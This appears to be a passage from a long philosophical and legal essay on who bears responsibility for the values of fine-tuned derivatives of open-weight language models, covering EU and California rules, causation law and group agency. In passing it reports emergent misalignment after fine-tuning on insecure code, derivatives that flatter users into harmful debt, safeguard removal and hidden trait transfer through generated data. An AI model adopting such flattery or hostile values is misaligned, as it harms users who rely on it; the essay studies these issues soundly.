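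Composer 2 is a rare derivative that might cross the threshold. If Robinson is right that a quarter of the computing power came from Kimi K2.5, Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot, which is nine times the threshold. Digital Applied reports that Kimi uses 32 billion weights per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations by the same formula. Composer 2's total would then be about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, slightly above the $10^{25}$ at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Both estimates depend on Robinson's one rounded remark, and Cursor could argue that a coding model is too specialized to count as general-purpose. But the more of the training Cursor claims as its own, the stronger the case for treating it as the provider.

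### Why the Commission counts compute

The best argument for the rule is that a small company can apply it. A developer can estimate how much computing power training will use before it starts, but can detect a change in behaviour only afterwards, and only by asking the right questions. Measured rates of emergent misalignment depend heavily on the test, so a legal duty tied to such a score would lead to frequent disputes.

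The rule also exempts most people who adapt models. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that those making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". Without a threshold, each of the thousands of people who upload a fine-tune to Hugging Face might need a copyright policy. Training a larger model on the same data takes more computing power, so the threshold is relative in order to treat small and large models alike.

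The European Commission concedes in its guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the one-third test, which it calls primarily forward-looking, and says in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The one-third threshold is indicative, however, and according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, the Commission will judge significance case by case. A much smaller retraining could in principle count if it turned a model into a serious danger.

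These are good reasons to spare small developers the full set of provider duties, but weaker reasons to require nothing of those below the threshold. An uploader could name the base model and describe the added data in a few minutes, and this would help the next person to build on the model far more than it would burden the uploader.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* summarizes a proposal by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg (2025) to sort modifications by type instead. They count system prompts, adding a document search and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. Substantial modifications include heavier fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. This comes closer to what changes a model's values, but someone still has to decide which fine-tuning is minor, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of insecure code might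 look minor. Even a system prompt can matter, since a one-sentence instruction more than halved Llama-2's misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' tests.

### The original developer's duties in California

California nearly adopted the opposite arrangement. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused or materially enabled "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In their safety testing, they would also have had to consider what others could do to the model after release. An exercise like OpenAI's with gpt-oss would have been an obvious way to comply.

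The bill would have shifted responsibility to a fine-tuner who used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and spent more than $10 million. For a model just large enough for the bill to cover, that much compute is 30 per cent of the original training, close to the Commission's third. The bill differed from the EU guidelines mainly in explicitly keeping the original developer answerable for derivatives that somebody else had retrained below these thresholds.

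The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected in Fortune in August 2024 that no developer can predict every use of its model, and that the bill would discourage open releases. This was a serious objection for open weights, but the bill required only reasonable care to prevent extreme harms, and it applied only to very expensive models. Its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down also extended only to derivatives they controlled.

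Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 but gave a different reason. He argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The same argument applies to the EU's one-third rule, which doesn't cover retraining that uses little compute, whatever its effect on the model.

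A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no comparable duty of care for derivatives. It keeps the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers above the compute threshold must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

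SB 53 is less clear about who counts as the developer of a descendant. Its total for computing power includes the original training run and later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this could cover someone who lightly fine-tuned another company's model, if the original had already passed the threshold. On a narrower reading, it only stops a company from avoiding the law by splitting its own training into stages. The question does not arise for R1's lineage, because DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about a thirtieth of the threshold amount of computing power. SB 1047 would not have covered the lineage either.

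### Proposals for regulating downstream developers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers three ways of dealing with people who modify other developers' models. Governments could regulate those people directly, require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.

Direct regulation would apply to the people who modify a model. They might have to test the result for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. But there are many of them, in many countries, and they often operate on a small scale. They may also not know enough about the base model to recognize what they have altered. Original developers usually have more money and expertise, but they cannot anticipate every modification, and strict duties might lead them to forbid harmless changes.

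Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both original and downstream developers, and including modification risks in any rules for original developers. They would then add targeted duties for downstream developers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order is sensible for closed models, where the original developer can inspect fine-tuning data or refuse a customer. It works less well for open weights, because the original developer loses those powers at release. Its remaining duties mostly come before release, such as filtering data, testing the model against hostile retraining and deciding whether to publish at all. The case for direct duties on modifiers is therefore stronger for open models than for closed ones.

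The person responsible for a harmful change may still be hard to trace. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times across several jurisdictions, and that one participant can introduce harmful behaviour that is hard to attribute. A duty to test would do little about an anonymous uploader, and anyone harmed would have trouble identifying whom to sue.

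Liability law could still reach some people whom the one-third rule leaves out, because the Commission's guidelines concern only the AI Act. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive covers software but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sold a service built on a harmful fine-tune could therefore face a claim even if it had used too little computing power to count as a provider, while a hobbyist who uploaded the same weights for free probably would not.

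## Whether one upbringing can be credited or blamed

People may want to divide responsibility for a derivative model's values the way courts sometimes divide compensation between several defendants. If a model built on Qwen flatters its users into bad decisions, somebody will want to know what percentage of the flattery came from Alibaba's training and what percentage from later fine-tuning. Geneticists have long argued about a similar question, how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from environment.

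### Why interacting causes have no fixed shares

Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006) that such questions usually have no answer, because causes that interact to produce a single event have no separate amounts to measure. If two bricklayers build a wall together, we can count how many bricks each laid. But if one only prepares mortar for the other to use, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick.

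Lewontin distinguished this from asking which of two possible causes was at work, such as whether a disorder comes from one rare gene or from ordinary genes and circumstances. That kind of question can have an answer, for models as well as people. When the quantized copy of R1-1776 apologized for not discussing Tiananmen Square, the apology clearly came from DeepSeek's training, not Perplexity's.

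Suppose that a certain fine-tuning makes base model A misbehave 20 per cent of the time and base model B 5 per cent of the time, and that neither misbehaves without it. For the fine-tuned version of A, leaving out the fine-tuning would lower the rate by 20 percentage points, and building on B instead would lower it by 15. These reductions add up to 35 points, although there were only 20 to explain, because 15 of the points required both base A and the fine-tuning and are counted in both reductions.

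Game theorists have a way of making such contributions add up. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, introduces the causes one at a time in every possible order, then averages what each one adds. The starting point here is base B without fine-tuning, where the rate is zero. Switching to base A adds nothing if it comes first and 15 points if it comes second. The fine-tuning adds 5 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second:

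$$\text{base A} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 15) = 7.5 \qquad \text{fine-tuning} = \tfrac{1}{2}(5 + 20) = 12.5$$

These shares do add up to 20, but they depend on having chosen B for the comparison. If the alternative base would misbehave at a rate of $r$ per cent after the same fine-tuning, and never without it, the shares become

$$\text{base A} = \frac{20 - r}{2} \qquad \text{fine-tuning} = \frac{20 + r}{2}$$

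Compared with a base that resists the fine-tuning completely, A and the fine-tuning get 10 points each. Compared with a base as susceptible as A, the fine-tuning gets all 20. Compared with a base that would reach 30 per cent after the same fine-tuning, A's share is −5, which would count as credit. A and the fine-tuning are the same in all three cases, and examining the weights cannot show which comparison is right.

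Statisticians often use the analysis of variance, Lewontin's main target, to explain differences within a population instead of single cases. Suppose a website hosts A and B, each with and without the fine-tuning, in equal numbers. The choice of base then accounts for about 21 per cent of the variation in misbehaviour, the fine-tuning for 58 per cent and the interaction between them for the other 21 per cent. If everyone applied the fine-tuning, the base would account for all the variation, and if everyone built on A, the fine-tuning would account for all of it. These shares would change only because the mix of models on the site had changed, since both bases would respond to training exactly as before.

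Lewontin also warned that even when genes account for all the variation in a trait within a population, a simple change of environment can alter the trait completely. Similarly, a value might be easy to train away even if it distinguishes all of one base model's descendants from all of another's.

Lewontin argued for studying the norm of reaction instead, a table of the results for every combination of genotype and environment. He thought this was impossible for complex human traits, because nobody can test the same genotype in a variety of environments. Researchers can do this with an open-weight model by copying the file and training each copy differently. Dividing credit or blame into shares makes sense only if a given fine-tuning adds the same number of points to every base. Liu and colleagues' results may come fairly close to this, since training on a single value had similar side effects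 in all four of their bases. But in Graham and colleagues' results, the same political examples moved GPT-4.1 much further than Gemma-3.

Such a table could show that model A is more susceptible than model B without identifying what in A's training made it so. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, similarly objects that Lewontin's own examples blur the difference between effects and the measurable factors behind them.

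### When a later choice breaks the chain

However, we can assign blame without working out how much each person contributed to the outcome, and one person's responsibility doesn't have to shrink because someone else is also responsible. When several people's wrongful acts combine to cause one harm, English-speaking legal systems commonly hold each of them liable for all of it, according to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation in the Law*.

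Being a necessary cause isn't enough for blame either. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, discusses the case of Hughes, an unlicensed and uninsured driver. He was driving carefully when another driver, who was overtired and high on heroin, swerved into his path and died in the collision. The accident would not have happened if Hughes had stayed at home, but the Supreme Court held that he had not caused the death, because there was nothing to criticize in how he drove. Similarly, the copy of Mistral-7B that called public education a joke could not have existed without Mistral AI, but this doesn't establish that the company did anything wrong.

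In the most influential account of where responsibility stops, the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a later act normally relieves the earlier person of responsibility if it is "free, deliberate, and informed", and if the later person means to exploit the situation and is not working with the earlier one. The House of Lords relied on this principle in Kennedy (No 2), where a man died after choosing to inject a drug that another man had supplied. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for their account in psychological experiments on how people pick out causes. On this view, DeepSeek is not responsible for the silences that Huawei and Zhejiang University added to R1, because both knew what they were working with and trained it for their own purpose.

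*Novus Actus and Beyond* points out that the formula fits other cases badly. In *Blaue*, a stabbing victim made a careful, informed decision to refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, and the court still held the attacker responsible for her death. The article prefers philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that the more a later act could be expected, the less likely it is to relieve the earlier person of responsibility, even if the act is voluntary. Feinberg also compared influencing someone to pulling a trigger. If a slight pull is enough, the person's own character explains most of what they do, but if it takes a very hard pull, the act belongs partly to whoever pulled.

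The article applies this to Wallace, a case in which a woman disfigured a former partner with acid. After many months of pain and worsening disability, he obtained euthanasia in Belgium. On Feinberg's approach, he chose deliberately, but the decision was also hers because only extreme suffering could have brought him to it. The jury did not find that she had caused his death, and convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

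Feinberg's two ideas support opposite conclusions about open weights. Anyone who publishes a capable model can expect strangers to retrain it, and some of them to weaken its refusals. But publishing the weights does very little to induce them to do so. Nobody pushed Huawei to make R1 more cautious about politics, except perhaps the Chinese regulators. It seems reasonable to hold the original developer responsible for what it could have done about the kinds of retraining it should have expected, and downstream developers responsible for their particular aims.

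The original developer's intentions matter too. Under a common-law maxim, no harm is too remote for liability if someone intended it. A company that released a model hoping others would remove its safeguards could hardly defend itself by saying that those people acted freely.

A later developer's carelessness protects the original developer less than malice does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a later person's act breaks the chain of causation only if, among other conditions, the person acted intentionally or, in some cases, recklessly. Negligence is not enough. Someone who deliberately makes a model hostile therefore takes over responsibility for it. Oddly, someone who makes it hostile by accident, through narrow fine-tuning to write code, may leave the original developer partly responsible, provided that developer was also at fault in some way.

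### Many hands and grown children

A bad result can also come from many contributions, none of which seems bad enough to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that traditional accounts of responsibility describe people whose acts have direct, well-defined consequences, a picture that technology complicates.

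Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a model on friendly conversations, a stranger merges it with another friendly model, and a company adapts the merged model to advise people about debt. The adapted model flatters its users, who borrow more than they can repay. The hobbyist never thought about borrowers. The stranger combined two popular models, and the company had no record of the data used to train either one.

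The merge makes the causes harder to identify. If either parent alone would have made the merged model flattering, replacing the other would have changed nothing, so neither seems to have caused the flattery. Lawyers face the same puzzle when two hunters fire at once and either shot would have killed the victim. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Hart and Honoré favoured counting an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough for the result. Each shot and each parent model meets this test, so each counts as a cause.

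People can exaggerate the problem of many hands. The company in the example gave people in debt a model of unknown history to use. It could have tested the model first on questions about borrowing, and the number of people who had already handled the model is a poor excuse for not testing it.

Parents shape someone and later lose control of them, so their responsibility for grown children should be a useful comparison. Honoré argued that people would lose their sense of personal identity if they had to share credit for every success with everyone who made it possible. A student's exam result would then belong equally to the student's parents, teachers and doctor. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. If the resulting child commits a murder, the doctor cannot be responsible for the victim's death.

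Parents are more involved than that doctor, and they can be at fault for cruelty or neglect however their child turns out. But their responsibility for what the child does normally declines as the child learns to judge its own values. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he begins to question what he is doing, gives up most of his old commitments and becomes a peace activist. By then, his father's training no longer explains much about him.

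When responsibility for a derivative's values passes from the original developer, it usually goes to another developer rather than to the model. This is more like adoption than growing up, except that the original developer keeps the original model and any number of other developers can adopt a copy.

### Four tests for a developer

These arguments suggest four tests of an original developer's responsibility. The first is dependence, or whether the descendant would lack the value if the developer had trained its model differently. Without dependence, there is nothing to credit or blame the developer for. The other three tests are matters of degree. Foreseeability is whether the developer could have expected the value, given what people knew at release. Control is what the developer could have done about it, which for open weights mostly means before release. Effort is how seriously the developer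 tried to make good values last through later training. All four tests apply to anyone whose model has descendants, including whoever trained the two Granite fine-tunes from which 128 other models descend.

DeepSeek's responsibility varies by behaviour. R1's original habit of avoiding political questions depended on DeepSeek's training, and DeepSeek could have foreseen and prevented it. When the habit returned in the quantized copy of R1-1776, DeepSeek was still partly responsible, but so was Perplexity, which had promised an uncensored model and could have tested the version it was running. DeepSeek is less responsible for the silences Huawei added, because they depended on Huawei's training. DeepSeek could have foreseen that a Chinese company would want a model that followed the regulations more closely, but it had chosen a licence that gave it no say. DeepSeek also deserves little credit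 for R1-1776's openness, though it supplied a model that knew enough to answer.

For the models trained on insecure code, it is harder to judge how much the result depended on the base model. The material for a hostile character probably came from pretraining. But if models from different makers respond to the same training in much the same way, as Liu and colleagues found for single values, another base model might have turned out no better.

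A downstream developer should take the base model as it is and test the result, even if a fault was hidden in the base. Courts apply a similar rule when someone injures a person with an unusually thin skull. The person who caused the injury is responsible for all of it, even though the weakness was already there. Before Betley and colleagues reported their work in 2025, hardly anyone could have expected that fine-tuning a model on insecure code would lead it to argue for enslaving humans, but someone who publishes an untested fine-tune in 2026 has much less excuse.

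Blame is hardest to assign when a student model picks up a trait by training on lists of numbers that a teacher model generated. A shared base makes the transfer easier, but the base's developer didn't create the trait and couldn't stop other people from training on each other's outputs. The person who trained the student saw only numbers. The person most likely to be at fault is whoever published the teacher without testing it or naming its base, because test results and the name of the base would have warned others of the risk.

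Developers that succeed in shaping values during pretraining become more responsible for the results. The good examples Tice and colleagues used in pretraining still reduced misaligned choices after ordinary post-training. A developer that used this method could therefore fairly claim some credit for a descendant's good behaviour, but would also have to answer for any mistakes that persisted in the same way. A developer whose sincere attempt failed would still deserve some credit for trying.

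OpenAI retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might, to study how dangerous it could become in biology and cyberattacks, so it can't claim that dangers there were unforeseeable. It did not study how easily someone could make the model deceitful. If the test of foreseeability covered only what a developer knew, OpenAI might have a better excuse if that happened, and developers would have a reason not to look. The test should therefore also cover what a reasonable developer would have found out. But there are limits to what anyone can find out. Williams and colleagues note that downstream developers can raise risks unintentionally, by improving a model's abilities for a legitimate purpose in a way that also helps someone do harm.

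### Claiming the good and disowning the bad

A developer might credit its careful original training when one derivative behaves well, and blame strangers' changes when another behaves badly. Both claims can be true, but they are suspect if the developer uses a different standard for each.

With the invented figures for base A, for example, the developer could avoid blame by comparing A with an equally susceptible base, which would make A responsible for none of the 20 points. If another fine-tuning improved A's behaviour by 20 points, the developer could claim credit for 10 of them by comparing A with a base that the fine-tuning wouldn't improve at all. An honest developer would name one realistic alternative base and use it in both calculations.

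A later developer's choices should also affect the original developer's credit and blame equally. If Huawei's free decision relieves DeepSeek of blame for one descendant, Perplexity's free decision should deny DeepSeek credit for another. Cursor played down Kimi K2.5's part in Composer 2 by saying that only about a quarter of the computing power went into the base model. If that entitles Cursor to most of the credit for Composer 2, Cursor should also accept most of the blame for its faults.

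Credit and blame have different requirements. A developer deserves blame only if it did something wrong, such as ignoring a danger that a careful developer would have noticed, and credit only if it did something good. A developer that never thought about its model's descendants earns little credit if they happen to behave well. One that worked hard to make honesty last could claim some credit for an honest descendant and reject blame for a dishonest one, provided that someone else trained in the dishonesty and the developer had taken reasonable precautions. A developer that made no effort might also escape blame for the dishonest descendant, but it could not claim credit for the honest one.

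### Could an edited agent own its values?

Whether a model could ever share responsibility with the people who trained it depends partly on how an agent must acquire its values to be responsible for acting on them. Philosophers explore this with stories about manipulation. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* describes two characters invented by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Chuck enjoys killing people and deliberately trained himself to have no reservations about cruelty. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists replace her values with Chuck's while she sleeps. The next day she decides that killing a neighbour fits her values, and does it. Many people would blame Chuck for his killings but not Sally for hers, although they now have similar values.

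In the reverse story, the psychologists give Chuck Sally's values, and he begins doing charitable deeds. Some philosophers think he deserves praise because he can now do the right thing for the right reasons. According to De Marco and Cyr, many people would give him no credit, just as they would not blame Sally. If those philosophers are right, an edited agent could deserve credit for good conduct in circumstances where it would not deserve blame for bad conduct.

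Mele's zygote argument places the manipulation at the beginning of a life. The goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. She assembles a zygote atom by atom so that it will grow into Ernie, a rational and self-controlled man who will perform a certain act thirty years later. The argument's first premise is that Ernie is not responsible for anything, because of how Diana made him. Its second is that Ernie's origin does not differ significantly from that of any normal person in such a universe. If both premises are true, nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

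Mele himself is undecided about the first premise. Schlosser rejects the second, though he says many consider this the strongest argument of its kind. Cova reports in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's intuitions don't support it.

Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, begins with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie by accident. Whether they used contraception has no bearing on Ernie's responsibility for an act he performs thirty years later. Fischer then changes the story so that they want a child, and finally so that they conceive Ernie intending him to perform that act. He sees no point at which Ernie's responsibility disappears, and replacing the couple with Diana makes no difference either. He concludes that whether people hold Ernie responsible will depend on whether they start from John and Mary or from Diana, and that there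 is no independent reason to prefer either starting point. His argument concerns only Ernie's responsibility, so parents who knowingly arranged for their son to commit a crime could be responsible too.

Training the original model is something like Diana's work, while fine-tuning seems closer to what the psychologists did to Sally. But fine-tuning can change a copy and leave the original model's values intact. A derivative may therefore have more in common with Ernie than with Sally.

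Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, would excuse someone like Sally if she had long held values that ruled out such an act, was responsible for having them, and then had them replaced without her consent, leaving her no old values with which to resist. An edited model doesn't meet these conditions unless the model before it was responsible for its own values. Mele's account therefore doesn't excuse the edited model, but it doesn't establish that the model is responsible either.

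Mele also imagines "minutelings", unconscious human bodies that scientists grow and then give a copy of a normal adult's psychology. A minuteling lives for a minute at most, and Mele takes no position on whether it would be responsible for a decision it made. A new derivative answering its first question resembles a minuteling, since its values came from elsewhere and it has no past actions of its own.

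John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require more of an agent's history, holding that agents must take responsibility for the process that produces their actions. Agents do this by believing, on appropriate evidence, that their choices affect the world and that they are fair targets for reactions such as resentment. This requirement is compatible with Fischer's view of Ernie because it concerns Ernie's own experience, not his makers' intentions. A developer could easily train a model to say that it accepts blame, but saying so would not meet the requirement. An AI agent that remembered its actions, saw their consequences and changed its view of itself accordingly would come closer.

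Mele doubts that the history of such beliefs matters so much. He describes Phil, a generous man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight, and the next morning Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Few people would deny him credit because of where the new belief came from. But Phil has a lifetime of his own good deeds, which a newly trained model lacks, so the example offers weaker support in the model's case.

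Harry Frankfurt went further and held that an agent's history doesn't matter at all. People are responsible for what they do wholeheartedly, as long as the desire they act on fits reasonably well with the rest of their psychology. On this view, an edited agent's new values could count as its own immediately. R1's political caution might still not count as R1's own, since it disappeared when the model summarized a text instead of answering a question.

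Hakli and Mäkelä take the opposite view. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values, but argue that it might still not be responsible, because engineering gave it these abilities. The usual reply, that engineers will add any missing ability in the next version, therefore doesn't answer their argument. But Hakli and Mäkelä rely on Mele's earlier work, and his more recent conditions give them less support. Under those conditions, an agent is excused if it lost values that it was responsible for having, and a robot built from scratch had no earlier values to lose.

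These arguments assume an agent with far more of a mind than many philosophers think present language models have. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that responsibility requires commitments that the agent owns and reasons that guide it, and that picking the next word at random from a set of probabilities is not a choice in this sense. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the social side of language, arguing that people judge what models produce but models don't take part in holding anyone, including themselves, to a commitment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks, and that the values it expresses can change with the wording of a question.

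Gogoshin, in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, examines how people hold each other responsible in practice and questions whether robots' lack of consciousness or empathy excludes them from responsibility. But if present models cannot be blamed, nobody can escape responsibility by pointing to what a model "chose". A later actor relieves earlier ones of responsibility only if it is a responsible agent, which is why the law does not let an adult shift blame onto a very young child.

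## Whether moral formation belongs to the model family

Someone who wants to improve the values of Qwen's descendants could retrain a single derivative, change the base model that the derivatives come from, or try to influence the people who do the training. Moral formation is the process by which an agent comes to have its values and habits of judgement, and each choice assumes a different view of where it happens. Sceptics would say that no AI model has a moral formation.

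### Forming each model separately

The best reason for treating each released model as the unit is that people use one model at a time. A user who asks R1-1776 about Taiwan gets the answer Perplexity trained into it, regardless of how Huawei's version would answer. Even moral vocabulary can differ within a family. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares the moral vocabulary of several model families. Models trained with human feedback used a wider range of words for concepts such as rights, dignity and fairness than base models did, and small ones resembled much larger ones from the same family. But the coding version of Qwen3-30B had a noticeably narrower moral vocabulary. Word counts don't show how a model would act, but they suggest that sharing a family name doesn't guarantee much similarity between models.

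Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) imagines this kind of upbringing. A company called Blue Gamma creates digital animals, or digients, and hires a former zookeeper, Ana Alvarado, to teach them. It sells copies to customers, who continue raising them at home. Blue Gamma later closes, and many owners lose interest and suspend their digients. Ana keeps one, Jax, and goes on raising him for years. Digients that had the same careful early upbringing end up with very different lives, and the company that began it no longer exists to help.

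The resemblance to open weights weakens after the sale. A digient learns from experience and remembers its teacher, while a downloaded language model does not change until someone trains it. Late in the story, a company that makes sexual companions offers to pay for copies of the remaining digients, which it would alter to suit its customers. Their owners argue about whether a digient is mature enough to consent, and one of the digients, Marco, wants to accept. Asking a base model for consent would show very little, because whoever asked could train it to say yes or no.

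Formation could also belong to the character a model plays, whichever weights produce it. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) compares users who recognize an unfamiliar reply as typical of Claude to listeners who recognize David Gilmour's style in a new guitar solo. The listeners don't have to think that the style is a person. In the same way, one character could appear in several models, and one model could survive a change of character. The paper is theoretical, so it remains to be tested whether people recognize a character or only spot pet phrases.

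If Loi is right, a developer who wants kinder models might do more good by publishing the training data for a kind character than by publishing one model with that character. Maiya and colleagues have already trained the same set of personas into three different models.

Treating every model as a separate pupil ignores what related models have in common. Some AI researchers make this point with Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah. It looks like about 47,000 trees, but they all share one root system and the same genes, so a forester could reasonably count 47,000 organisms or one. The "Pando problem" is that there are also several sensible answers to what counts as an individual AI. Loi relays six from Douglas and colleagues (2026): the weights, a single running instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, and a model together with the system around it. Douglas and colleagues tested whether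 models can adopt these as descriptions of themselves, but adopting a description would not make it correct.

Pando, an aspen grove with a single root system, resembles a closed model more than an open lineage. When millions of people talk to one set of weights on a company's servers, the company can change every conversation by changing those weights, much as a disease in the roots could affect every trunk. Downloaded copies are more like cuttings planted in other people's gardens. They start with the same genes, but later changes to the parent's roots don't affect them.

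### The lineage as a historical individual

A developer that improves a base model before release gives every descendant a better start, including those whose makers never think about values. There is some reason to hope this works, since some of the benefit of Tice and colleagues' good examples survived ordinary post-training. But R1's descendants have no politics in common, so it is hard to say what "the values of the R1 family" could refer to.

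Biologists have had similar trouble with species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have struggled to find traits that all members of a species share and nothing else has. The evolutionary forces of mutation, recombination and random drift make it hard for any trait to stay both universal and unique.

In *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), the biologist Michael Ghiselin argued that a species is an individual, meaning one particular thing, though not necessarily one organism. He thought people had been wrong to look for a class. Gold is a class, because any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from. On Ghiselin's view, the name of a species is a proper name, like "Canada". The species has no instances or defining properties, and its organisms are parts of it, as Ontario is part of Canada.

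Hull (1978) argued in *A Matter of Individuality* that species can play their role in evolution only if they are historical entities, located in space and time. On this view, an animal on another planet that matched a tiger in every detail would not be a tiger, because it would have no tiger ancestors.

Model lineages fit the description well. R1-1776 belongs to R1's lineage even though it contradicts R1 about Taiwan. A Qwen model that learned to imitate R1 perfectly would not belong, because its weights came from elsewhere. Lineages also have something like a life history. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families on Hugging Face grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. People can therefore speak of a lineage as one thing without finding a value that all its members share. A survey of the members would describe the lineage as it is now, and later derivatives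 could change the result.

The fit is worse when it comes to competition. Ghiselin defined a species as the largest unit whose parts compete with each other to reproduce, and compared species to firms in economics. Derivatives compete for downloads and for developers to build on them, but a derivative of Qwen competes with derivatives of Llama as much as with its own siblings.

The thesis is also more contested than it once was. Evolving Thoughts' *Vale Michael Ghiselin* (2024), an obituary, reports that it "basically carried the day" in the philosophy of biology until quite recently. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a rival account, in which a species is a cluster of traits that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. On Hugging Face, the shared habits of the people who fine-tune models seem to be an important part of that mechanism. If Boyd's account is better,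 any explanation of why the models in a family share traits has to include the people who train them.

Even if Ghiselin and Hull are right, their argument shows only that a lineage is one thing, which doesn't mean it can be educated. The Danube, for example, is one thing with a long history, but nobody can educate it. Breeders can change a species and developers can change a lineage, but they do it by altering what later generations start with.

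### What a group agent has and a lineage lacks

Some things with many parts can learn, at least in a sense, as when a hospital discovers that its handwashing rules are failing and adopts better ones. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives three conditions for an agent of any kind: it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that List and his co-author Philip Pettit treat these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. On their account, an organized group that meets them is therefore an agent in addition to its members.

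List counts companies, courts and states as agents, but not the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, or workers merely because they strike together. A political party can be an agent even while its members fight over its aims, provided that explaining what it does requires treating it as one. Some philosophers think this approach underestimates how much members manoeuvre against each other, and doubt that it helps predict the behaviour even of human groups.

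R1's descendants could therefore disagree about Taiwan and still form an agent if something organized them, but nothing does. Although each derivative may have something like beliefs and goals, the lineage has none of its own, and an answer from R1-1776 is not an action by the lineage.

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together but are not yet a group agent. The group has no standing way of making plans, so nothing about it determines what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead. A model lineage is even further from being a group agent, since its members don't need to do anything together.

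Human group agents also need members who knowingly play their parts, though some may do so unwillingly, like a worker whose only alternative is starvation. They also need someone who can speak for the whole group and make commitments on its behalf. Mistral AI could promise that its next model will be more honest, but nobody is in a position to promise that about the lineage of Mistral-7B.

Polling a lineage's members would not be a reliable way to determine the lineage's position. Pettit explains why with a puzzle about majority voting, illustrated below with invented answers from three derivatives.

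| Derivative | May an AI criticize China's government? | May it criticize America's government? | May it criticize both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each derivative is consistent, but the majority would allow criticism of either government and forbid criticism of both. Pettit reports that a similar problem can arise under almost any procedure that settles each question from the members' views on that question alone. A committee that noticed the contradiction could discuss it and reverse one of the votes. In Pettit's view, a group that does this is forming a mind of its own. A lineage has no meeting at which this could happen, so a claim that "Qwen's descendants believe" something can only be a statistic about the individual models.

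Pettit allows that ant colonies and beehives pursue goals without spokespeople or votes, because each insect follows more or less mechanical routines that keep the colony going. Many copies of one model working on the same task might come to resemble a hive, since their identical weights could make each copy fairly predictable to the others. At most, that would make one deployment an agent, and R1-1776 and DeepSeek-R1-Safe would still have no task in common.

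### Tradition as an alternative

People can share a moral education without forming a single agent. *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry* opens with MacIntyre's claim that "There is no way to possess the virtues except as part of a tradition." In *After Virtue* (1981), he described a living tradition as an argument that continues through history, partly about the goods the tradition exists to pursue. Doctors at an old hospital may disagree about what good medicine is, and on his account that disagreement is a sign that their tradition is healthy.

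This seems promising for a model lineage because it allows members to differ while sharing a source. But an argument requires more than opposite answers. The parties must know each other's views, accept some common standard for settling the matter, and be able to change their minds. R1-1776 and DeepSeek-R1-Safe meet none of these conditions. They don't interact unless somebody arranges it, and a conversation between them would not change either model's weights.

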